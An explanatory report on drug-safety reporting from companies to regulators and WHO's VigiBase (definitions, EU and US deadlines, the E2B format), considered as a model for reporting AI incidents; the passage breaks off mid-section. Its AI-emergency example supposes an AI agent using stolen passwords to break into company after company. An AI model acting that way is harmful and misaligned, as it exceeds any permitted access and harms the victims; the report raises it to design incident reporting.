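# Drug safety reporting from companies to WHO's VigiBase, and its use as a model for AI incident reporting

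## Adverse reaction reports and the three levels that pass them on

Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harm, especially after they go on sale, and finding out which harms the medicines caused. Much of it starts when a patient or doctor suspects that a medicine did harm and tells either the company that sells it or a national authority. The company must pass what it learns to the regulator, and national centres send their reports to VigiBase, a global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization (WHO). The system began in 1968 and now covers nearly every country. Because it routinely carries reports of suspected harm from private companies to an international body, it is a natural model to consider for reporting accidents with artificial intelligence (AI).

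### What trials miss

Before a medicine gets a licence, its maker tests it in clinical trials. According to WHO, these trials study a fairly small number of selected people for a short time. Some side effects therefore appear only when a more mixed population takes the medicine, including people with other diseases, or when people have taken it for years.

About half of 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 had been given to fewer than 1,000 people before approval, according to *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026). The counts come from public assessment files and include everyone who received at least one dose, even healthy volunteers. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines, 333 for orphan medicines (which treat rare diseases) and 9,772 for vaccines. The median for a new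 medicine was about 1,900 people in 2011 but has generally stayed below 900 since 2017.

If a reaction affects one patient in N, the chance that trials of n patients include no case is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/N). With 1,787 patients, a reaction that affects one in 1,000 has about an 83% chance of appearing at least once. For a reaction that affects one in 10,000, the chance is about 16%, and with 333 patients it is about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the company would need to treat about 3N patients, or 30,000 for the one-in-10,000 reaction. A single case also proves little. If a patient has a heart attack, for example, the investigators have no strong reason to blame the drug, because people also have heart attacks without it. Yet once a million people take the drug, the same one-in-10,000 reaction will harm about a hundred of them.

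Trials can also miss slow harms because they may not last long enough. For long-term medicines against diseases that do not threaten life, an international guideline from 1994 recommends testing on at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues found that, of the 154 ordinary long-term medicines in their sample, 54% met the six-month standard and 73% met the one-year standard. The first figure is probably too low, since the public files gave no six-month number for 57 of the medicines. But even a company that follows the guideline in full can miss a harm that takes two years to develop.

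### Events, reactions, case reports and signals

Regulators define their terms strictly because legal duties depend on them. Many of the terms come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules. The current version is the *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the medicines regulator of the European Union (EU). It took effect in the EU in March 2026.

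An *adverse event* is any "untoward medical occurrence" in a patient who has taken a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A man who starts a blood-pressure tablet on Monday and breaks his wrist on Thursday has had an adverse event. An *adverse drug reaction* is a harmful and unintended response to the medicine, meaning a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. If the man's doctor suspects that the tablet made him dizzy and caused his fall, the fracture becomes a suspected adverse drug reaction.

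The guideline also counts an event as a reaction if someone reports it without a study having asked for it, even if the reporter gives no view about the cause. People can therefore report events without proving what caused them, so the databases hold suspicions, some of which are coincidences.

How urgently a company must handle a reaction depends on whether it is *serious* and whether it is *unexpected*. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, is life-threatening, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is an important medical event that doctors judge comparable. It counts as life-threatening only if the patient was in danger of dying at the time; a mild reaction that might have killed in a more severe form does not count. A reaction is unexpected if the product's official labelling does not mention it, or describes it as milder or otherwise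 different from what the patient suffered.

A *case report*, officially an individual case safety report, describes what happened to one patient. It needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a reaction (or another reportable occurrence, such as an overdose). It is a *spontaneous report* if a patient or clinician sent it without being prompted by a study. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) also counts reports as spontaneous if people send them after a newspaper story, a warning letter to doctors or a class action lawsuit, so a sudden rise in reports may reflect publicity as much as harm.

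A *signal* concerns a medicine rather than a single patient. EMA defines it as information, from one or more sources, that suggests a new causal link or a new aspect of a known one, and that is likely enough to be worth checking. One broken wrist would probably not qualify, but a dozen falls among people taking the same tablet, most of them after a dizzy spell, might. A known side effect might also qualify if it becomes more frequent, more severe, or more common in an age group it rarely affected before.

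A signal does not prove that the medicine caused the suspected reaction, as EMA's *Signal management* stresses. In the EU, specialists first check whether the documents support a signal. A member state or an appointed lead assessor then decides whether it should go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, EMA's expert committee on the safety of medicines. The committee sets a timetable, weighs all the available data and determines whether regulators need to act. It may also refute the signal, which means that nobody can establish a causal link at that point. People have to make a decision at each of these steps, which adds to the time the reports take to arrive.

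### Thalidomide and the founding of the WHO programme

The international part of the system grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Doctors prescribed the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness, and in the early 1960s it emerged that it could deform their babies' limbs. It harmed about ten thousand children worldwide, according to *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting*, an article on why health workers fail to report.

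In 1963 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, responded with resolution 16.36. According to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre, the country's national centre, the resolution reaffirmed the need for early action to spread information on adverse reactions rapidly. As quoted in Pal's *Medicines Safety in WHO*, it "invites" rather than orders member states to arrange "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions", in particular after a drug's release for general use.

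Five years later WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring as a pilot project. According to Edwards and Olsson's *WHO Programme* (2002), the ten countries that took part already had national reporting systems, and the aim was to make it easier to detect rare reactions that trials had not revealed. The United States paid for the pilot at first, and its office was outside Washington, according to the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen (2011). The journal also explains that a rare side effect takes too long to show in one country, and that a shared database can expose it sooner. If 20,000 people in a country take a medicine and one in 10,000 reacts badly, there should be about two cases in that country, and doctors may report neither. Across ten such countries, there should be about twenty.

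So national systems came first, and the international database had reports to collect from the day it opened. That order matters for anyone copying the design in another field.

The programme's daily work moved to Uppsala in 1978, according to *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* by Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). WHO dates Uppsala's status as a collaborating centre, an outside institution that works on WHO's behalf, from 1977. Membership has grown since the 1970s. The programme had 165 member countries in 2019, according to *WHODrug*, an article on the dictionary that the programme uses for the names of medicines. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) gives a total of 182 by December 2025, but its breakdown of 159 full members and 22 associates adds up to 181. According to UMC, about 99% of the world's population lives in member countries.

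A country can join the WHO programme years before it has a working national reporting system. Belize joined as an associate in 2020 and became a full member only in June 2026. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) had helped connect databases in the region to VigiBase, and its *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026) credits the promotion largely to the country's better ability to exchange data.

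### Three levels, and who can act at each

A case report can pass through three levels. First, the drug company hears of a suspected reaction from a doctor, a pharmacist, a patient or a medical journal, writes it up and sends it to the regulator, within 15 days if the case is urgent. Second, a national centre collects reports from companies and those that clinicians and patients send directly. The health ministry or another national authority sets up this centre, as Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC)'s *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains, and in many countries it is part of the drug regulator. The EU adds a regional database, EudraVigilance, which EMA runs. Third, UMC receives the national centres' reports, stores them in VigiBase, searches them for patterns and gives all programme members access to the pooled data.

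These levels differ greatly in their power to act on a danger. The company owns the product, so it can immediately add a warning, recall a batch or take the medicine off the market, but it stands to lose money by doing so. The regulator can compel a reluctant company because it can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence the company needs to sell the medicine. It can also attach duties to the licence from the start. Of the 498 medicines that Bouwman and colleagues examined, 410 came to market with plans for extra safety monitoring, and for 43 of them that monitoring was a condition of the licence.

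UMC has no comparable power. It can tell members about a worrying pattern, informally or in a published analysis, and recommend a closer look. WHO cannot force action either. *Fluid Fakes, Contested Counterfeits*, an article about WHO and fake medicines, points out that WHO is not an international regulator and cannot enforce its decisions on member states. If UMC's analysts spot a danger that no single country has noticed, they still have to take their warning back to a national regulator or a company, and someone there has to agree with it, before any patient is safer.

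### AI incidents and AI emergencies

An equivalent route for AI would run from the firm that builds or operates a system to a national authority, and then to an international body. It would need its own definitions of what to report.

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a hospital uses an AI tool to sort patients by urgency, the tool ranks a woman with a heart attack as a minor case, and she dies in the waiting room.

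A *near miss* is an event that almost became an incident. It would be a near miss if the tool made the same mistake but a nurse noticed that the woman was grey and sweating and fetched a doctor in time. In medicine, the ICH guideline uses the term similarly, for a medication error that did not reach a patient, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches at the counter.

An *AI emergency* is an AI incident in which harm can spread within hours or days unless someone acts. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself) might use stolen passwords to break into one company's network after another, adding victims with every hour of delay. The hospital's sorting tool could also cause an emergency if a faulty update reached a thousand hospitals overnight.

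Could a chain like the one for medicines carry reports of AI incidents from firms to national authorities and then to an international body? In which AI emergencies would it be too slow to help?

The evidence from medicine comes first, starting with the legal and technical documents that govern each step. It then covers records of how late and incomplete the reports are, and retrospective studies of how soon reports exposed a danger, both in ordinary times and in emergencies. The evidence from AI follows, starting with the arguments for and against copying the system, then the first incident rules and databases, and finally a comparison of the timing of one fast-moving emergency with the reporting deadlines.

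## What a drug company must report, and by when

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist in Portugal phones a drug company on 3 March about its gout tablets. A 58-year-old woman on his ward has been taking them since January and has acute liver failure. He leaves his name and number and gives no opinion about the cause. The European and US labels warn of raised liver enzymes (a sign of liver stress in a blood test) but do not mention liver failure.

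In the EU, the company's main duties come from *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the law on medicines for human use, as later amended. If the company also sells the tablet in the United States, it must follow eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a federal regulation that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The ICH guideline published by EMA supplies much of the detail for both sets of rules.

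The EU's reformed medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). But EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028, so for now companies still have the duties described here.

### Where a company must look

Under the directive, a company must record every suspected reaction it learns of, inside or outside the EU, and may not refuse reports from patients or clinicians. Under § 314.80, US companies must promptly review information from any source, foreign or domestic, including journal articles and unpublished scientific papers.

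The ICH guideline also covers newspaper stories and lawsuits. Under it, a company should regularly screen its own websites and apps, but does not have to search other people's. If an employee sees a reaction on a patient forum while looking for something else, the company has to review it. If the company studies the forum deliberately, it must deal with every reaction it finds in the posts it reads. This is a weakness in the design, because a company can avoid that work by never opening the forum, without breaking any rule.

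One journal article can lead to duplicate reports about the same patient, because several companies often sell the same substance and the article may not name the brand. A company that cannot rule out its own product must presume that the patient took it. To reduce this duplication, EMA has run a service since July 2015 that searches the literature on companies' behalf. The service created over 58,000 cases in its first ten years, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies need not report cases from the journals that EMA monitors for the substances on its list, but they must still monitor all other journals.

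### What makes a report valid

A report is valid once it has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a medicine and a reaction. Under the ICH guideline, the company only needs to know that a particular patient exists, not who the patient is. One detail is enough, such as an age, an age group, a sex or a set of initials. The pharmacist's call would have met this requirement if he had described the patient only as "a woman", and his profession would have been enough to identify him as the reporter. If he had asked to stay anonymous, the company would still have had to send the report, as long as it knew he was a real person.

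A forum username is not enough to identify either the patient or the reporter. A bare number of patients is not enough either. Suppose the pharmacist had said only that twenty patients on the tablets had liver failure. The company would have to try to get the missing details, but the deadline for individual reports would not start until it could link a reaction to a specific patient. The test exists to keep out duplicates and fabrications and to make follow-up possible. It suits a system that counts patients one at a time, but it works badly for a vague warning about many people.

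### Day 0

The time limit runs from day 0, the date on which anyone working for the company, including a contractor, first has enough information to see that the report is valid. If the pharmacist had reached an outside call centre that answers the company's phones, day 0 would still be 3 March, even if the call centre had not passed on his message until 9 March.

The reporting clock starts at a different point for some sources. When a patient describes a reaction on the company's own website, the clock starts when the post appears, even if nobody at the company has read it. For a journal article, it starts when the company or its contractor finds enough information in the text, which may be long after publication. In the United States, § 314.80 lets a firm that is named on the label but does not hold the licence, such as a distributor, pass a report to the licence holder within five days.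 The licence holder then has its usual 15 days, so the report may take 20 days to reach FDA.

Day 0 depends on what the company knows, so the harm may have happened much earlier. If the woman's skin turned yellow on 20 February, eleven days passed before the pharmacist phoned, and no company deadline covers that time. Under the directive, member states must encourage doctors, pharmacists and patients to report, but each state decides whether to oblige health professionals to do so.

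### Serious, and unexpected

Next, the company has to classify the case. Acute liver failure is serious here because the woman is in hospital and her life is in danger.

The liver failure is also unexpected, because it is far more severe than the raised liver enzymes mentioned on the label. § 314.80 gives a similar example, in which the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label refers only to raised enzymes or hepatitis. A reaction that a pharmacologist could have predicted from the drug's chemistry is still legally unexpected if the label doesn't list it.

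The ICH guideline settles most doubtful cases in favour of faster reporting. A company that is unsure whether a reaction is expected must treat it as unexpected. A known reaction becomes unexpected if it kills the patient, unless the label warns that it can be fatal. A warning about a whole class of drugs does not automatically make a reaction to one of them expected. Because labels differ between countries, the same case can be expected in one country and unexpected in another.

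### The deadlines in the EU and the United States

The EU deadline depends on whether the case is serious, and the US deadline on whether it is both serious and unexpected. The routine deadlines for spontaneous reports about a medicine on sale are as follows.

| Type of case | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected, from any country | 15 days | 15 days ("alert report") |
| Serious but expected, domestic | 15 days | Next periodic report |
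| Serious but expected, from abroad | 15 days | No routine individual report |
| Non-serious, domestic | 90 days | Next periodic report |
| Non-serious, from abroad | No routine individual report | No routine individual report |

These are calendar days, and day 0 does not count, so 4 March is the first day. The company must therefore report the Portuguese case by 18 March in both the EU and the United States. If the pharmacist had called about a mild rash instead, the company would have had until 1 June to report it in the EU and would not have needed to send FDA an individual report.

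The rules differ most for serious reactions that are already on the label. In the United States, a company includes these in periodic reports, which are due 30 days after the end of each quarter for the first three years after approval, and 60 days after each anniversary of approval from then on. If the company learns of an American patient's reaction at the start of a reporting period, FDA may not receive the case for about four months, or about 14 months for an older medicine. The EU would receive the same case within 15 days.

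FDA can therefore concentrate on new dangers, but it may learn late that a known danger has become more common. Changing a drug's label also changes which cases need a fast report. Once the gout tablet's US label lists liver failure, the next such case counts as expected, and the company doesn't have to report it within 15 days unless it is worse than the label describes.

EU companies also write periodic reports, which under the directive must weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks and include sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken it. Case reports don't include that estimate, which is needed to judge how common a side effect is. Ten cases of liver failure are a much higher rate among a thousand users than among ten million. The licence sets how often periodic reports are due. For older licences without a set schedule, they are due every six months for the first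 two years on the market, then yearly for two years, then every three years.

### Coding, sending and following up

Before sending the case, the company codes it by choosing the standard term for acute liver failure from MedDRA, a medical dictionary, so that a search will find the case whatever words the pharmacist used. The company must also keep the pharmacist's own words or an accurate translation of them. Staff add a short narrative of the patient's history in chronological order, and they should not fill gaps with guesses.

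In the EU, the report goes directly to EudraVigilance. One submission covers every member state, because the directive bars states from adding their own reporting duties unless they can justify them on safety grounds. In the United States, the report goes to the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), formerly FAERS. Most large companies transmit reports from their own database to the regulator's, and since 1 October 2026 FDA has required them to use the newest version of the E2B format. Companies without that technology can enter cases in a web form.

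A first report often lacks detail, so the company has to ask for more. The ICH guideline gives the highest priority to cases that are both serious and unexpected, and it recommends specific questions over a general request for information. In the United States, the company must promptly investigate every case it sends as an alert report. If it cannot get an answer, it should keep a record of its attempts.

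Suppose the company submits the Portuguese case on 18 March, and on 25 March the pharmacist calls back with test results that rule out viral hepatitis. The results make the tablet a more likely cause. They also make 25 March a new day 0, so the company must send a follow-up report by 9 April. Correcting its own typing error would not set a new deadline. If a non-serious case turns out to be serious, the company has 15 days from the date it learns this. Follow-ups make up much of the total number of reports. According to EMA, EudraVigilance holds over 31.2 million reports about nearly 17.9 million cases, or about 1.7 per case.

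### Why nobody has to prove the cause

Because the pharmacist's call is a spontaneous report, it counts as a suspicion that the tablet damaged the woman's liver, even though he did not say so. If the company disagrees, it can add its own clearly labelled assessment, but it cannot withhold the report on that ground.

This rule makes sense because one pharmacist with one patient can rarely establish a cause, and the company has a financial interest in finding another explanation. If companies could discard cases they judged to be coincidences, regulators might never see a pattern across ten hospitals, because each case would look weak by itself.

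US law also makes reporting less risky for the company. Under § 314.80, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and the company may deny that its report is such an admission. Without this rule, a company that expects lawsuits would have a strong reason to argue about every case before reporting it.

The drawback of these rules is the volume of reports they produce. In 2025, EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines on the market, or about 4,900 a day. EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. Most reports do not reveal a new danger by themselves, but comparing the two figures would understate how many are useful, because a signal usually rests on many reports and old reports help to assess new ones.

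The quality of reports suffers as well. A message that a woman felt dizzy after taking a named tablet can be valid even if it gives no age, dose, dates or other illnesses, but an assessor can do little with it. Patients sometimes provide details that health professionals leave out. EUPATI's *EudraVigilance*, part of a course that teaches patients about medicines, cites an evaluation of the United Kingdom's Yellow Card reporting scheme. The evaluation found that 47% of patients described how the reaction had affected the patient's life, compared with 12% of health professionals.

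According to EUPATI, health professionals sometimes report a reaction only when they are already convinced that the medicine caused it. That test is stricter than the law's low threshold, and they apply it before the company has heard about the reaction.

### Clinical trials have a faster deadline and a stricter test

eCFR's *§ 312.32 IND safety reporting* requires the sponsor of a trial under US rules (usually the company developing the drug) to tell FDA about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. For other serious and unexpected suspected reactions, the sponsor has 15 days from the day it decides that the case qualifies. It must also warn all the investigators giving people the drug.

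In return, the sponsor may report an event as a suspected reaction only if there is evidence that the drug caused it. One case is enough when the event is rare and drugs are a well-known cause, as with liver injury, one of the examples in § 312.32. If the Portuguese woman had been taking the tablet in such a trial, the sponsor would have had to report her case to FDA by 10 March. But for heart attacks in a trial of elderly smokers, the sponsor would normally have to compare the groups and show that people on the drug had more of them.

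A trial sponsor can meet this stricter test because it knows who took the drug and usually has a comparison group. Once a drug is on sale, the company doesn't know who took it or how many of those people would have fallen ill without it.

The routine rules for medicines on sale have no 7-day deadline. A company has 15 days to report a death, the same as for a night in hospital, although far more people may be taking the drug than in a trial. A plausible reason is that a sponsor can stop the next dose for everyone in a trial, so a few days' warning is more useful there. Companies have shorter deadlines in emergencies, which a later section describes.

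### What the 2025 revision changed

ICH agreed the first version of its guideline in 2003. The 2025 revision, E2D(R1), keeps the four elements and the 15-day limit. Most of the new material covers information that companies gather in a planned way, such as through market research, studies of social media posts or patient support programmes (in which a nurse might call patients to help them keep taking a medicine). Reports from these activities count as solicited. A company sends them to the regulator only if it or the reporter sees at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused the event.

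The revision also narrows the definition of a patient support programme, which must now include two-way contact with patients or health professionals. A scheme that only delivers medicines or hands out vouchers no longer qualifies. According to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), EU companies had until now treated reactions from all such programmes as solicited. If a patient mentions a reaction to the person who delivers the tablets, the report is now normally spontaneous, so the company can no longer drop it after deciding that the medicine did not cause the reaction.

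When a company plans to collect data without a formal study protocol, it must also write down what it is trying to learn, which data it will use and how it will handle any reactions it finds. Inspectors can then check whether a company that read thousands of posts about its own drug dealt properly with the harms they described.

Companies in the EU had until 18 September 2026 to adapt to the revision. Support programmes that were already running can keep the old definition. In the United States, FDA announced its version, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data*, on 6 March 2026. It replaces the guidance from 2003. FDA already accepts new codes that mark a report as coming from a support programme, market research or a digital platform. EMA is to add these codes to EudraVigilance later. Until it does, EU companies must file reports from support programmes under "other studies".

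### What backs the duty

EU law requires each company to have a named, qualified person who is responsible for its safety system. This person must live and work in the EU and be available to the company at all times. The company must give the person's name and contact details to the national authority and to EMA. Regulators then know whom to call if something goes wrong, and having a named person makes it harder for the company to claim that another department was responsible for safety reports. The company must also audit its safety system regularly and record the main findings in a file that the authorities can ask to see.

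Inspectors check whether the system works in practice. Companies hire contractors for much of this work, and authorities can inspect those firms too, according to an updated EU guideline described in *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2026). US companies must keep their records of adverse events, including raw data and letters, for ten years. In an inspection manual archived in 2004, FDA told inspectors who found serious deficiencies to copy the firm's written procedures and check whether it had enough qualified staff. If there were too many reports to review, they were to focus on the drugs most likely to cause unexpected reactions.

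The directive requires each member state to set its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so fines can differ from country to country. The strongest sanction in § 314.80 is the loss of the licence, which FDA may withdraw if a company fails to keep records and make reports. Withdrawal is hard to use for a few late reports, because patients who need the medicine would lose access to it.

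Since December 2025, EMA has also had a much milder tool: EudraVigilance automatically notifies everyone who submits reports, including national authorities, whether they met the deadlines. The notices cover only submitted cases. If the Portuguese company had written the pharmacist's message on a notepad and lost it, no notice would show the missing case, and an inspector would have to find it in the phone records.

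## The E2B format for electronic reports

The company in the Portuguese case must submit the same report to both EudraVigilance and FDA by 18 March. Authorities in other countries where the gout tablet is sold may also ask for it, and a partner firm that markets the tablet under another name may need a copy. Each recipient has to read the report, check whether it already holds the case, and store the report where a search will find it.

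E2B, the international standard for case reports, specifies both what a report contains and how computers encode it. ICH wrote the current version, R3, and US companies can read it in FDA's *E2B(R3) Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs) Implementation Guide* (2022). Reports used to be sent mainly on paper forms that differed between countries, such as the British Yellow Card and the American MedWatch form. Electronic forms would differ too if each authority designed its own. If 50 companies reported to 30 authorities that each used a separate format, the companies would have to build up to 1,500 converters in total. A shared format would reduce that to 80, one for each organisation.

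### The blocks of a message

Each R3 message contains one case report, though a company can send many messages in a batch. The outer layer of the message names the sender and the recipient, and the recipient doesn't usually keep this layer. The report itself has six blocks, labelled C to H.

Block C holds the administrative details, including the case numbers, the dates on which information arrived, and whether the report is spontaneous or comes from a study. It also gives the reporter's country and profession, and any journal reference. One field records whether the case qualifies for fast reporting under the rules of the sender's country. Those rules differ between countries, so a recipient elsewhere can't rely on this field.

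Block D records the patient's age, sex, weight, earlier illnesses and earlier drugs. It also has fields for the cause of death and autopsy findings if the patient died, and for the parent's details if the patient is a baby harmed by a medicine the parent took.

Block E describes the reactions and repeats for each one, so every reaction has its own dates, outcome and seriousness. It also records the country where the reaction happened, which may differ from the reporter's country, for example when a tourist falls ill in one country and sees a doctor in another.

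Block F lists each test with its result, its unit and the laboratory's normal range. It includes tests that rule out other causes, so the hepatitis results that the pharmacist phoned in on 25 March belong here.

Block G lists the drugs and gives each a role. The reporter may suspect that the drug caused the reaction, suspect that it interacted with another drug, or mention it only because the patient was taking it at the time. The fourth role is for a prescribed drug that the patient never received, for example because the pharmacy handed over the wrong box. Doses are entered as an amount, a unit and the interval between doses, so 5 mg four times a day becomes 5, mg, 0.25, day. Another field records whether the treatment was changed or stopped. If the patient recovered after the doctor withdrew the drug, that is some evidence that the drug caused the reaction. A further field records whether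 the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again.

The same block has a grid for opinions on whether the drug caused each adverse event. In an example from the guide, a patient has three adverse events. The reporter gives an opinion on two of them, and the company assesses all three by two methods, so the grid holds eight opinions. A recipient can see when the company disagrees with the reporter. The Portuguese pharmacist gave no opinion, so his part of the grid stays empty.

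Block H holds the narrative, which every report must include and can run to 100,000 characters. The narrative covers facts that fit no other field, such as a weekend the woman spent picking wild mushrooms. The reporter's and sender's comments go in separate fields, which keeps the company's argument apart from the pharmacist's account.

Most reports lack some of this information, and a blank field can mislead. A blank history of alcohol use could mean that the patient doesn't drink or that nobody asked. For many fields, R3 lets the sender give a coded reason instead: nobody asked, someone asked but the reporter didn't know, the question doesn't apply, or the sender is withholding the answer for privacy. But the privacy code reveals that the information exists, and in some circumstances that alone could breach confidentiality.

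### The Portuguese case in twelve fields

Suppose the pharmacist calls in March 2027 and the ward stops the tablets the same day. Twelve of the fields in the company's first message might then look like this. The company name and case number are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Worldwide case number | PT-GOUTCO-00417 |
| Date first received | 20270303 |
| Qualifies for fast reporting | True |
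| Reporter's profession | Pharmacist |
| Patient's name or initials | Withheld for privacy |
| Age when the reaction began | 58 years |
| Reaction in the reporter's words | *Insuficiência hepática aguda* |
| Reaction as coded | The MedDRA code for acute liver failure |
| Seriousness | Life-threatening: true; hospital stay: true |
| Start of the reaction | 20270220 |
| Role of the gout tablet | Suspect |
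| Action taken with the tablet | Withdrawn |

The reaction's start date is 20 February because the first symptom anyone noticed, the yellowing of the woman's skin, appeared that day. If the pharmacist had known only the month, the company could have entered 202702.

Each seriousness box accepts "true" or "no information", but not "false". If the disability box is marked "no information", an analyst can't tell whether the patient had no disability or the reporter didn't mention one.

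### One number for the life of a case

The worldwide case number consists of a country code, a short name for the organisation that first sent the case electronically, and that organisation's own number for it. Anyone who passes the report on adds their own number in a different field and lists earlier senders' numbers, but must not change the worldwide number. It stays the same even if the company merges and changes its name.

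The prefix is useful because, without it, cases from different databases can have the same number. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) searched VigiBase for FDA cases by their FDA case numbers. They got some false matches because other national databases use similar numbers.

The worldwide number identifies an electronic report and its copies, so one patient can have more than one number. If the pharmacist also reports the woman's liver failure directly to Portugal's national centre, the centre will give that report a new worldwide number. Nothing in the two numbers links them, so databases also need software that finds duplicates by comparing the contents of reports.

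When the company sends its follow-up in April, the case numbers stay the same but the creation time changes. This time is recorded to the second and serves as the version number. The date of the most recent information changes from 3 March to 25 March. If the company only wants to correct its own typing error, it marks the message as an amendment, gives a reason and leaves that date unchanged.

An entire case can also turn out to be wrong. Suppose the pharmacist rings again to say that he mixed up two charts and the woman never took the tablet. The company then sends a nullification, again with a reason, which voids the earlier report. If the nullification was a mistake, the company has to start again with new numbers.

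Anyone who forwards a report may not alter the medical facts without new information, but may replace the assessment of seriousness, the opinion about cause and the sender's comments with their own. They also replace the date of first receipt with the date they received the report themselves. If a regulator gets the Portuguese case on 18 March and forwards it, the forwarded copy gives 18 March as the date of receipt, although the company had known about the case since 3 March. If the sender filled in the date the reaction started, the final recipient can still compare it with the date the report arrived, but that alone doesn't show how long each organisation in the chain took.

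### How words become countable terms

Codes from the MedDRA dictionary let a computer count reports together when they describe the same reaction in different words. One reporter may write "acute liver failure", a Portuguese pharmacist may write *insuficiência hepática aguda*, and a patient's son may write that "her liver packed up". The coder chooses the lowest-level term, the most specific kind in the dictionary, that is closest to what the reporter said, and enters its code. Higher levels group the terms, up to whole organ systems, so an analyst can count only cases of acute liver failure or all disorders of the liver and bile ducts.

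WHODrug is a similar dictionary for medicines. A company may sell one product under different names in different countries, and WHODrug links those names to the active substance, so that reports about the Portuguese and American brands are counted together. According to Barrett and colleagues, VigiBase uses both dictionaries and also links drugs to a standard classification of medicines. R3 was meant to identify products by international codes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Those codes weren't ready when ICH wrote the guide, so the guide lets senders give the name of the substance instead. Senders must always include the product name that the reporter used.

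Coding makes counting possible but discards detail and adds some error. A coder could reasonably record the son's message as "liver failure", and a count of "acute liver failure" would then miss his mother's case. Barrett and colleagues note that coders have more room to disagree over reactions than over drugs, so their duplicate-finding software gives less weight to a mismatch between reactions.

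Coders may also split a case differently. In the guide's example, a patient has fever, chills, sneezing, muscle pain and headache. If the reporter calls this a flu-like syndrome, R3 lets the sender highlight that diagnosis as the reporter's main concern. If the reporter lists only the symptoms, the case may enter the database as five separate reactions, without flu-like syndrome among them.

Coding problems are worst for new kinds of harm. If MedDRA has no suitable term, the coder must use clinical judgement to pick the nearest one, and two coders may pick different ones. The first cases of an unfamiliar reaction could therefore end up under several headings, each with too few reports to attract attention. Subscribers can propose new terms, and a group of doctors reviews every proposal, but someone must first notice that a term is missing.

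An E2B report can keep the reporter's words in a field of up to 250 characters and in the narrative. A person who reads the report can recover much of the detail lost in coding, but a simple count by code doesn't include that detail.

### Checks at the gateway

An R3 message is an XML file, meaning plain text in which labelled tags surround each item. XML can store accented Portuguese letters and Japanese characters as well as English text. A companion file called a schema specifies which tags may appear and in what order, so software can check a message's structure. The underlying design comes from ISO and Health Level Seven (HL7), a body that writes standards for health data.

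Companies that report to FDA from their own databases send these files through an electronic gateway. The recipient's software checks them and returns an acknowledgement, first for the batch and then for each report. The batch acknowledgement shows that the recipient accepted everything, that some reports need attention, or that the software couldn't read the file and the company must send it all again. The acknowledgement for each report shows whether it loaded or a fatal error stopped it. A short text can explain the error, or warn of a smaller fault in a report that did load.

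These checks catch a missing mandatory field or a date in the future, but they don't verify that the report is true. If a clerk types 85 instead of 58 for the woman's age, the gateway will accept it. A positive acknowledgement proves only that the report arrived in a readable form.

The standard also has recipients acknowledge messages only from organisations with which they have already agreed on identifiers. This suits large companies that report every day, but a small firm with its first serious case needs a simpler way to report. In the United States, it can use FDA's web form.

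### R2 and R3 compared

R3 replaces R2, whose text dates from 2001. According to FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), R3 differs mainly in its new and expanded fields and in how it treats seriousness and handles attachments.

| | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| File type | SGML, an older relative of XML | XML |
| Seriousness | One answer for the whole case | A separate answer for each reaction |
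| Supporting documents | Separate from the report | Inside the report |

The change in how reports record seriousness affects what analysts can count. Suppose the Portuguese woman also had a mild rash. In R2 the whole case is serious because of her liver failure, so a search for rashes in serious cases would include hers. In R3 the company can mark the liver failure as serious and leave the rash unmarked.

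Documents are now included in the message itself, and links to files stored elsewhere aren't allowed. This makes messages bigger, but an assessor who opens the case ten years later won't find a dead link. Slides from Japan's medicines agency, PMDA, also list changes such as amendments, coded reasons for missing data and greater use of standard code lists.

### Fourteen years from agreement to the US deadline

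ICH approved the first E2B guideline in July 1997, and FDA issued it in January 1998. After pilot projects in the EU, Japan and the United States, ICH revised the guideline in November 2000 and published the revision, now known as R2, in February 2001.

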